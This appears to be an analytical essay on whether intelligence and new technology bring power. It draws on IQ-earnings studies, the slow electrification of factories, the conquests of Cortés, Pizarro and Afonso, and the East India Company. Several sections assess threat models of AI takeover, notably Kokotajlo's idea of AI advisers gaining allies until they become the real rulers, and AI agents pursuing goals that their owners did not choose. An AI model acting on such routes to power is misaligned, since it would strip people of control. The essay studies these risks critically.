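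High pay can also rise without any change in ability. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) uses Swedish records to show that the talent of finance workers did not improve, on average or at the top, during decades in which their wages rose sharply. It concludes that these workers captured a growing surplus through bargaining power that their test scores do not explain.

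### Politicians and managers

Sweden also has unusually complete data on political office. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared every municipal politician and national legislator with the rest of the population. For men, the data included the army's cognitive score, on a scale of 1 to 9. Psychologists also gave men who scored at least 5 a leadership score, based on such things as whether they could hold a group together.

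Dal Bó and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that politicians were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the population. This held even after accounting for family background. The politicians came about evenly from all social classes, so their higher scores did not just reflect rich families dominating politics. This is good evidence that competence helps people win office in a well-run democracy, but not that the effect is large. Grace describes the scores of elected representatives as a slightly shifted curve.

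Politicians are also no cleverer than people in other prestigious jobs. Among Swedish accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament, differences in prestige were unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023). A judge and an accountant may have the same score, but the judge can send people to prison because that power comes with the post.

Personality seems to matter more than intelligence for winning political office. *Personality traits and cognitive competence in political selection* linked Finnish army test scores to election results and found that personality scores predicted political success more strongly than cognitive scores did. Among the cognitive tests, the verbal score mattered most and the visual puzzles least.

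Intelligence can also bring influence without office. Mollerstrom and Seim (2014), in *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, cite research that found more able people are more likely to vote and to become leaders. They asked Swedish men how much income the state should redistribute, from 0 to 100%. One standard deviation of extra ability lowered the answer by 5 percentage points, as much as an extra $35,000 of yearly income did. If able people vote more and want different policies from other people, policy may move towards their preferences even if none of them has noticeable power individually.

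The main source on leadership in general is *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), which pooled 151 samples. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, rising to 0.27 after a correction for many samples containing few people of low intelligence. Judge, Colbert and Ilies judged this considerably lower than researchers had previously thought.

Leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their test scores. People may follow whoever matches their picture of a leader, and they may also assume that whoever is in charge must be clever. Grace observes that fame and fortune often go to people who display their intelligence, such as writers and comedians, and less often to the scientists and engineers who use it to make decisions. She allows that this may only reflect which fields give most of the reward to a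 few winners.

Very high intelligence may make managers seem less effective as leaders. John Antonakis of the University of Lausanne and his colleagues tested 379 middle managers at private companies in 30 mostly European countries. Fradera (2017) reports that their average IQ was 111. Ratings of their leadership improved with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then declined. One explanation is that people find it hard to follow somebody who thinks very differently from them. But the study is weak evidence that high intelligence harms managers in general, because it measured only how others rated them and, with an average of 111, probably included few people far above 120.

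In science, where results depend less on what followers think, greater ability seems to help even among the most able. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes a study of children who scored in the top 1% at age 13. Those in the top one in ten thousand went on to earn more doctorates, patents and tenured posts than those who had only just qualified. More intelligence gave them more power-to, in the form of discoveries and inventions, even at levels far above the point where it stopped distinguishing well-paid Swedes from very well-paid ones.

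### Clever people and clever countries

Average IQ predicts a nation's success better than a person's IQ predicts their income. The economist Garett Jones's explanation is that people in countries with higher average scores save more and cooperate better, which benefits everyone around them. For example, an engineer who improves a power station raises the pay of people who could not have designed it. Correlations between a person's IQ and their own income would miss most of this benefit.

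The national scores are a weak basis for such a large claim. Many studies have relied on tables by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who in 2002 had test results for 81 countries and estimated scores for 104 more from those of nearby or similar countries. Many of the test results came from small, unrepresentative samples, and critics have accused Lynn and Vanhanen of passing over African samples with higher scores. International school tests use far better samples, but their results depend partly on schooling.

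Even with perfect data, a high correlation between countries' average intelligence and average income would not show that one person's intelligence raises other people's incomes. Suppose intelligence raised each person's own income only slightly and luck determined the rest. In a country of 50 million people the luck would average out, so countries with higher average scores would nearly always be richer, though only by a little, and the correlation would be close to 1. Averages also hide variety among the Finnish conscripts. Their average ability rises smoothly through the upper part of the earnings scale, yet in Terviö's draft about a quarter of the men near the bottom of the scale had higher scores than the typical man at the 80th percentile.

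As Jones can point out, the gaps in income between countries are far too large for the small individual effect to explain, but they also reflect differences in law, war, geography and history. If he is right about spillovers, a country that used many capable machines could gain a great deal, while each machine gained little.

### From people to machines

All these modest correlations are open to the reply that people differ little in intelligence compared with how much a future machine would differ from them. A link that is weak within a narrow range can be strong across a wide one. Professional basketball players are nearly all tall, and height may be a poor predictor of which of them is paid the most, but a team of people of average height would lose to any of their teams.

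The 2,000 Elo points that Grace cites between the best and worst chess players show how wide the human range can be. The scale turns a gap of *d* points into the stronger player's expected share of the points:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent over many games, and one rated 2,000 points above can expect to score about 100,000 times as much. People clearly differ widely at chess, but much of that gap comes from years of practice at one game, and broad ability may vary less. The width of the human range also doesn't limit how far machines can exceed it. Chess programs kept improving after they beat the world champion, until no human could expect to win a game against the best of them.

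Chess skill has brought very little power to the people who have it. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, gave up a bid for the Russian presidency in 2007 because, he said, nobody would rent him a hall for the nomination meeting that the law required. His case supports the narrower conclusion that an enormous lead at one task does not spread to others. It is weaker evidence about a system with an equally large lead at every task.

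Studies of people can't show what a machine would gain by being more intelligent than us. IQ ranks people against one another, so it has no unit for measuring how much more intelligent a machine is. Extending the curves beyond the human range doesn't help either, because extra intelligence would add nothing to pay if the Swedish plateau continued, but each step would add more than the last if the Finnish curve did.

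The tests also leave out much of what helps people reach powerful positions. In Finland, scores for traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation were about as strongly related to earnings as cognitive scores were, and the two kinds of score correlated at only 0.41. An AI system might have or lack these traits regardless of its skill at mathematics. Developers might train it to be persistent and persuasive because customers want that.

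Inherited position is harder to replace. Everybody in these studies could own property, sign contracts and, in most cases, stand for election, so the correlations measure what intelligence adds for people who already have those rights. An AI system has none of these rights, and its skill, unlike a person's, is easy to copy.

A system could still try to persuade people to give it what the law doesn't. The closest human evidence gives little support to the idea that intelligence would help, since its correlation with success in negotiation is 0.07. But that figure comes from five studies with 862 people in total, none of whom faced an opponent far more intelligent than any human.

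## Technology: how slowly inventions changed economies, and who gained

A high test score mainly helps the person who has it, but anyone who can buy a machine can use what it does. Steam engines and electric motors could do more work than any person or horse, yet decades passed before either raised the typical worker's output much, and the inventors seldom gained the most.

### Electric motors in American factories

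In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly while microelectronics and fibre optics were advancing rapidly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, compared this with the electrification of factories. In 1899, about fifteen years after the first factory installed a motor, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. They took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

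Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually powered a whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

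The first electric motors in factories replaced only the steam engine. The owners of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance away, but the weavers upstairs worked as before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A department with no work could switch off its motor, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so a 25% saving on fuel lowered the total cost by less than 1%.

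Much larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Manufacturers could remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes could carry materials through spaces that belts had blocked, and the US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. In 1901 a professor of engineering collected reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. These were manufacturers' own estimates, and early adopters had reason to be enthusiastic, but the national figures eventually rose too.

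The horsepower figures below come from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, and the rest come mostly from Devine. The last two columns are indexed so that 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive | Motor horsepower | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 0.5 million | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 million | 167 | 59 |
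| 1919 | just over 50% | 15.6 million | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 33.8 million | 322 | 75 |

American factories produced more than twice as much in 1919 as in 1899, but they used three times as much capital and nearly 75% more hours of work. Over the next ten years, their output rose by 64%, with slightly fewer hours of work and only about 8% more capital.

By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption mainly to the cost of scrapping factories that still worked. Electricity from power companies also became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because political changes freed the companies from regulation by individual towns. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design for electricity from the start.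 Some old factories never changed, and one in Maine was still using line shafts to make shoes in 1962.

Higher wages, as well as electricity, contributed to the surge in productivity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the hourly wage in industry, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. This gave firms a reason to reorganise regardless of how their machines were powered. David and Wright think that electrification and higher wages reinforced each other.

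Workers became harder to replace as factories electrified. A stoppage could disrupt an entire electrified plant, so employers put a higher value on reliable people who stayed. In this case wages rose as machines improved, but much of the rise was due to the scarcity of labour.

### Steam, and the spread of inventions between countries

Steam took even longer. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to growth in output per worker in Britain. Between 1760 and 1800 it added about 0.01 percentage points a year, or about 0.4% over forty years. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870 at about 0.41 points a year, or roughly 8% over twenty years. James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769, so the largest benefits came eighty to a hundred years later.

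Steam power spread slowly for a partly different reason. Early steam engines burned so much coal that water power remained cheaper for many mills, and efficient high-pressure engines spread through British factories only around the middle of the nineteenth century. Much of the delay was due to the engines themselves, whereas electric motors were already good but factories had to be reorganised to benefit from them. Slow growth after an invention can therefore mean either that the machine is still poor or that its users have not reorganised. Better AI systems would solve the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

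Crafts's method measures steam's contribution through engines and railways, so it can leave out wider effects, such as a new industry that grew up because a railway connected two towns.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied a great deal and was shorter for newer technologies. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. A country might get its first telephones early and still have few of them decades later.

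The shortening lag is a reason to expect AI to arrive quickly almost everywhere, but we should be cautious about inferring much from its arrival because the gap in use is widening.

### The stages between an invention and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor base their AI forecast on this kind of history. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages, each with its own limits on speed.

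| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Innovation: making products | An AI code editor | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably, and some faults appear only in use |
| Diffusion: early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Users need time to learn, and errors may be dangerous |
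| Diffusion: adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

They expect the whole process to take decades. Better AI may shorten the first stage without shortening the last by much. For example, a hospital that gets a more accurate program still has to decide who is responsible for the program's mistakes.

The stages also affect each other. The program AlphaZero learned chess in only a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, since developers had to make them safe enough for easy roads before they could collect data on harder ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

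Some of these limits are easier to remove than others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models (which reason at length before they answer) nearly a year after their release. Use rose when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so that users didn't have to learn anything. Their example of a harder problem is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although better equipment exists and the delay in adopting it is very costly.

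### Attackers and critics

The argument about slow adoption is about organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor made this explicit in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. They point out that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. For example, a thief who uses a model to break into a bank's computers needs no new management structure or regulator's approval.

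How much harm attackers can do depends instead on whether a new capability helps them more than it helps defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to invest in defences, and they think testing models before release could give defenders more time. This exception matters a lot for power, because taking access without permission is one route from competence to influence, and the history of factory motors gives no reason to expect that route to be slow. Slow adoption may even help attackers, because many defenders are hospitals, utilities and government offices that have to go through it.

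The AI Futures Project rejects the comparison with older technology. A hospital that wanted a sepsis program in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the program to its records and train its doctors. A doctor today can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. The doctor can use ordinary language and an existing phone and network, so the chatbot fits into the work much as a human assistant would.

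That makes early adoption fast, but the first motors were also easy to fit into existing work. A doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot is doing roughly what the Taftville mill did, adding new technology to an old way of working. The check may well save a patient's life, but larger changes in how hospitals provide care would probably require reorganizing the work, such as by letting nurses treat patients whom only doctors treat now. That depends on the law and on doctors' consent.

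The critics' better point is that AI might help with the redesign. Unlike a motor, which could not plan a new factory layout, an AI agent can rewrite old software, plan a new workflow and teach the staff to use it. The AI Futures Project notes that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and it expects future self-driving systems to need so much less data that two decades of road tests would be unnecessary. But teenagers can rely on existing licensing and insurance systems, while a new kind of driver has to wait for people to create suitable ones.

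Old investments may slow AI less than they slowed electricity. A software firm has no drive shafts or factory buildings to write off, and a new firm can organise itself around AI from its first day. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to adopt fastest, since they know the systems best and face little regulation. It thinks they could then use much better AI to remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut bureaucracy. Its forecast thus depends on AI influencing governments, which is part of what a theory of AI's power has to explain.

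Neither side can work out from this history how many years AI will take to change the economy. The example of electrification suggests that the speed depends on how much existing equipment and organisation a new technology makes obsolete, and on who would lose by replacing them. By that standard, AI should change software companies well before it changes hospitals.

### How much inventors keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices.

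He put the innovators' initial share at about 7% and judged that it shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up. A simplified calculation shows how the two figures lead to such a small total. Suppose an innovation is worth the same amount to society every year. Let *a* be the innovators' initial share, *d* the rate at which it declines, and *r* the discount rate, which makes later gains count for less. Their share of the total value is then

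$$s = \frac{a\,r}{r+d}$$

With a = 0.07, d = 0.20 and r = 0.09, a discount rate chosen to match his result, the share is 2.2%. If the profits declined by only 5% a year, the share would be 4.5%. Innovators keep little mainly because their share starts low, and competition then reduces it further.

The estimate is an average inferred from profits across the whole economy, so some inventors kept far more and many got nothing. Even 2.2% of a $10 trillion gain is $220 billion, enough to fund extensive lobbying. An AI company could also keep more than past innovators did if it held back its best model and used it to compete with its own customers. Still, the estimate is good evidence against assuming that whoever creates the most value will keep most of it.

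James Watt's steam engine saved coal by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder stayed hot. His partner, Matthew Boulton, brought money, a factory and political connections. In 1775 they persuaded Parliament to extend Watt's patent to 1800, and they sued rivals. They typically charged Cornish mines a third of the money that the engine saved on coal compared with an older one, and both men died rich.

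Trevithick, Patel's example of an inventor who died poor, did as much as Watt for the later spread of steam. He too took out a patent, in 1802, but he had no partner like Boulton, moved from one project to the next, and spent about ten years in South America, where war ruined his mining ventures. He left an important pumping engine of 1812 unpatented, and Parliament gave him no reward when he petitioned for one. The mine owners of Cornwall still profited from his engines. They owned the copper and tin, which put them in the position of the licence holder in the earlier bargaining example, and after 1800 they could choose among several good engineers.

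The two men were similarly skilled inventors, as far as anyone can judge. How much of the value each man kept depended on his legal protection, capital and friends in Parliament.

### Inventing and using, at the level of states

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about why some countries overtook others during industrial revolutions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that how widely a country used general-purpose technologies mattered more than whether it led the world in inventing and selling the most advanced products, which is a common explanation. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and are useful in many industries. Using them widely requires large numbers of competent engineers, whom a few brilliant laboratories cannot replace.

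One of Ding's cases is the rivalry between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany had the better scientists and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, the high technology of the time. The United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries, and it trained many mechanical engineers for ordinary firms. Ding argues that these strengths made the United States, rather than Germany, the leading economic power.

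The United States also had a huge home market and abundant natural resources, advantages that had little to do with training engineers. Gavin Wright argued in *The Origins of American Industrial Success* (1990) that American manufactured exports depended heavily on those resources. Ding compares only a few industrial revolutions, so it is hard to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of training engineers.

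His thesis is also about economic leadership, and a lead in a single technology can matter more in war. In 1913 a German company began making ammonia from the nitrogen in air. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates a year later, a few large plants using this process kept its army supplied with explosives, which helped Germany fight on for years. It still lost to a coalition with more people, food and industry.

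If Ding is right, the country with the best AI model may gain less than a country whose hospitals, factories and ministries use a slightly worse one well. The ammonia plants suggest an exception for capabilities that a government can use directly.

### Machines that served other people's aims

In all these cases the gains went to people, whether inventors, mine owners, workers or customers. Some old machines controlled themselves in a limited way. Watt fitted his engines with a governor, a pair of weights on a spinning shaft that swung outwards and reduced the steam when the engine ran too fast. This kept the engine at a steady speed, which the mill's owner chose.

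AI agents can already choose intermediate steps that nobody specified, and an agent might in future pursue a goal that its owner did not choose. We can't use Nordhaus's 2.2% or Watt's third of the coal savings to estimate how much such an agent would take, because both figures describe how people divided the gains among themselves. They are a better guide to AI that does what its owner wants. Even with that kind of AI, the past delays are less certain to recur, because people had to work out how to use every earlier technology, and AI might do some of that work itself.

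## Conquerors and companies: how small groups came to rule large ones

Small groups of people have taken over societies much larger than their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thinks these conquests show how an AI system might do the same. His *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) argues that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more strength than the rest of the world combined, to take over. The conquerors he describes had only a modest lead over their opponents.

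| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire, from 1519 | Inca empire, from 1532 | Ports around the Indian Ocean, from 1506 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Weapons | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, new to the Incas | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon, though some opponents had more guns |
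| Disease | Smallpox, from 1520 | An epidemic before he arrived | No part in the outcome |
| Local allies | Tlaxcala and other cities | Some of the Inca generals | Local rulers' rivals |

The guns of the time were poor. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says they took two minutes to reload, so the Spaniards mostly fought with swords. Many also swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

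Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the Europeans' success. Suppose Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He thinks the Europeans also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. But the 500 warriors would also have lacked ships, reinforcements and a distant king to speak for, so the thought experiment can't show that strategy and diplomacy made the difference.

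### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with 13 horses and a few cannon. The governor of Cuba had withdrawn his permission for the expedition. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000.

In September the Spaniards reached Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought its army and survived, and the Tlaxcalans then decided to join them. According to the archaeologist David Carballo's *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a refuge and knowledge of how the Aztecs fought.

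The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan in November and stayed for 235 days. In the traditional account, which Kokotajlo follows, Cortés took the emperor Montezuma hostage and ruled through him. The historian Matthew Restall disputes this in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). According to a review in The New York Review of Books, no letter or minute by the Spanish captains survives from those months, although Cortés had been a notary and the captains were rebels who needed documents for their defence. Restall infers that Montezuma kept governing until war was close, and that the Spaniards were in his power. The reviewer objects that Restall leaves out several witnesses, some hostile to Cortés, who reported that Montezuma had accepted the Spanish king as his overlord.

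In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés surprised and defeated it, then added the survivors to his own army. Soon afterwards the people of Tenochtitlan rose up, Montezuma died, and the Spaniards fled the city with heavy losses on the night of 30 June and took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox spread through the region that year and killed people on both sides.

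The final siege began in May 1521. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors with 400 boats. By these figures, about 99% of the besieging army was indigenous. When the city fell in August, 980 Spanish soldiers were present. Between 2,600 and 3,000 had landed in Mexico since 1519, and about two thirds of them had died.

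### What the allies wanted

Restall had already argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that a small number of Spaniards did not bring down great empires on their own. In Publishers Weekly's summary, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. According to the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's review of Restall's later book, the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital, including a detour to the city of Cholula. Historians had long struggled to explain the massacre that followed there as Cortés's idea. Restall attributes it to the Tlaxcalans, because Cholula had recently left their alliance to join the Aztecs.

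Another old explanation was that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. Camilla Townsend points out in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that one of the first people to claim this in print was Cortés's former chaplain, who published in 1552 and had never been to the Americas. The allies had ordinary political reasons for joining Cortés, though they misjudged what would follow. Carballo explains that a dominant city in Mexico normally took tribute and left its subjects to run their own affairs. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect an empire that would govern them directly.

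Spain at first lacked the people and money to govern directly, so indigenous nobles went on running their cities. In Mexico City they were still doing so in 1620, under a Spanish viceroy. Meanwhile, epidemics and forced labour reduced the population by about 90% in eighty years, and European settlers moved in. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century, but its warriors had become much less important. Military skill helped defeat the Aztecs, but disease and migration had more to do with why Spain, rather than Tlaxcala, ended up ruling Mexico.

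### How much military skill explains

Spanish fighting ability mattered. Restall himself gives the long steel sword a large part in the victories. The art historian Samuel Edgerton replies in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004) that Restall underrates cavalry, because the Aztecs and Incas had no horses and no effective defence against a charging lancer.

Three episodes help separate the Spaniards' contribution from their allies'. Tlaxcala fought the Aztecs for decades before 1519 without Spanish help and never took Tenochtitlan. In June 1520 the Spaniards, who had horses and guns but only a few thousand allies, had to flee the city. In 1521 they returned with tens of thousands more allies and captured it, which neither side of the alliance had managed alone. The comparison is rough, since by 1521 the attackers also had boats on the lake, the city of Texcoco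 had changed sides, and smallpox had killed Montezuma's successor.

Narrow military skill explains why the Spaniards survived their first battles and why Tlaxcala wanted them as partners, but not the size of the army that won. To raise an army that size, they needed broader abilities, such as finding out who hated whom and making promises that people believed, and an empire with many enemies.

Kokotajlo's talk makes room for this. He calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". People tend to back the side they expect others to back, so each victory brings new allies for the next battle. If every success multiplies a force by *g*, a force that starts with $N_0$ people has, after *n* successes,

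$$N_n = N_0\,g^n$$

A force of 500 people needs about eight successes to reach 100,000 if each one doubles its size, and about 29 if each adds a fifth. If it loses more people in each battle than it attracts, it shrinks and disappears. So a small advantage can decide whether a group grows to rule an empire or dies out. This seems to be the strongest part of Kokotajlo's argument, and it doesn't require the conquerors to be geniuses.

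Taking power this way depends on people being willing to join. In Kokotajlo's version for AI, two groups of humans are in conflict, and the group with AI advisers wins. By the end the advisers are the real rulers, because enough people obey them to put down those who don't. People would have to keep obeying the advisers after the common enemy was gone. At that stage Spain had a growing number of settlers and soldiers, but AI advisers would need some other hold over their allies, such as control of the weapons or of work that nobody else could do.

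### Rulers, ports and the Crown

In Peru, capturing the ruler mattered much more than it did in Mexico. Pizarro arrived just after the emperor Atahualpa had won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro promised to come in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and took him prisoner. Atahualpa's troops held back, probably because they feared Pizarro would kill him. For months Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa and, after murdering him, ruled through others, notably Manco Inca. He could do this because the Incas already had officials and subjects who obeyed commands from the top. The Maya of Yucatán and Guatemala had no single ruler to seize, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

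Afonso's campaign best shows what is possible without an epidemic, but he wanted ports rather than whole empires and conquered much less. In 1513 he attacked Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it, so Muslim merchants could still carry spices to Egypt. Kokotajlo's claim that Afonso had completed his plan by that year is therefore too generous.

The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans in Asia usually had to defer to stronger local states. Europeans dominated the sea partly because those states cared little about it, according to a review in the New York Journal of Books. StrategyPage's reviewer notes that Asian and African armies quite often inflicted disastrous defeats on Europeans on land, but adds that Sharman does not properly explain Britain's later success in India.

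The conquerors won territory through skill but kept less of it than one might expect. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, the Portuguese king replaced Afonso as governor in 1515, and Cortés died near Seville in 1547 as a political outcast. The lasting gains went to the Spanish and Portuguese crowns, which had the legal authority to appoint officials, grant land and send more ships.

### The East India Company

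The conquest of India is a closer parallel to modern business, because a company carried it out. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Later charters allowed it to raise troops, make war on non-Christian rulers and administer justice in its settlements. The company also needed permission from the Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India. In 1717 one of them let it trade in Bengal duty-free for 3,000 rupees a year.

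The East India Company was good at trade long before it could conquer anything. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughals and lost, and had to pay a fine and beg the emperor's pardon to get its trading posts back. Seventy years later the empire had broken up into competing states, so the Company faced one ruler at a time. By then it had also trained Indian infantry in European methods to fight its French rivals.

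The East India Company got its chance in Bengal, India's richest province. The ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, had quarrelled with his commander Mir Jafar and with the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who financed much of the province's government. Mir Jafar and the bankers conspired against him with Robert Clive, a Company officer. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against Siraj ud-Daulah's roughly 50,000. Much of the larger army stood aside because its commanders were in the plot. Mir Jafar became ruler and paid for the help. One history puts the Company's immediate gain at £2.5 million and Clive's at £234,000.

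Tax revenue then turned the trading firm into a state. After the Company won again, at Buxar in 1764, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. It had shipped silver to India to buy cloth, but now it could buy the cloth with Bengal's taxes and spend the rest on soldiers, who conquered more land, which brought in more taxes. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India, and in the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 men, mostly Indians.

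Commercial skill made this possible. The Company could borrow from Indian bankers, keep accounts and pay soldiers on time, which many of its opponents did not manage. It also had the Royal Navy's help at sea. But its skill at trade brought it almost no territory in its first 150 years, and became political power only when the Mughal state weakened and local partners wanted a hired army. Those partners were in much the same position as the Tlaxcalans. Mir Jafar, for example, soon came to depend on the Company, which deposed him within three years.

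Most of the Company's directors in London had not planned an empire, but their letters took about six months to reach Bengal, and by then their officers had often acted. Some officers came home with fortunes while the Company ran short of money. In 1770 a famine killed at least a million people in Bengal, and the Company kept collecting taxes.

Two years later the Company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy, which gave Parliament a chance to intervene. An act of 1773 began to regulate the Company's rule in India, and another in 1784 put its political decisions under a board of ministers. Because the Company's charter needed renewal every twenty years, Parliament could add conditions each time. It ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its right to trade at all in 1833. After a large part of the Company's Indian army rebelled in 1857, the Crown took over its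 territories and troops.

### Grace's argument about corporations

Grace, who argues against the usual argument for AI takeover, tests it by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that the same reasoning applies. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals differ from humanity's, and a firm that cared only about revenue might be useful for a while and then do serious harm. Corporations can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and they seek power. The argument therefore implies that they should end up controlling the future. Since most people regard corporations as a source of real but manageable problems, she concludes that the argument proves too much.

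Grace expects defenders of the argument for AI takeover to answer that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations are not intelligent or coherent enough. She accepts that these differences may matter, but says defenders must then include them in the argument and show that AI lacks the same restraints.

The East India Company's reliance on people restrained it, but only partly. Its employees put their own enrichment ahead of its profits, so it was far less single-minded than a person with the same resources. Its soldiers could also refuse orders, and when enough of them did in 1857, the Company lost its empire. But it still taxed a starving province. A company staffed mostly by AI agents would lose much of this restraint unless the agents refused harmful orders or people kept the power to overrule them.

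Law also restrains companies. Parliament could control the Company because it granted the charter, commanded a stronger military and could lend money. Even so, Company rule ended only 85 years after Parliament's first act to control it. The people of Bengal, who had most reason to object, had no vote on these acts. In Bengal, a corporation did take over a country, and nobody strong enough to stop it enforced a law against it. Grace's comparison is therefore reassuring about companies under a strong state, but less so about companies in general.

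Governments are arguably a better comparison than companies, since they are the most powerful organisations people have built. Their record is worse. Some have killed millions of their own citizens, and several have built nuclear arsenals that came close to being used. Governments also forbid companies to own such weapons, so companies may pose only a modest danger partly because stronger organisations keep them in check. Still, no government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever.

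Grace's objection defeats the simple version of the argument, that greater ability and a goal of one's own are enough to bring control. It doesn't settle whether AI systems would be restrained as strongly as modern companies are.

### Expeditions and companies that failed

All these cases share a weakness as evidence, because people mostly remember the conquerors who won. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his examples to suit his argument. He knew of Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them from the same period, and found Afonso. This shows that successes clustered among Europeans of that time. But he was searching for successes, so we learn little about how often such attempts failed, and these three could have come from six attempts or a hundred.

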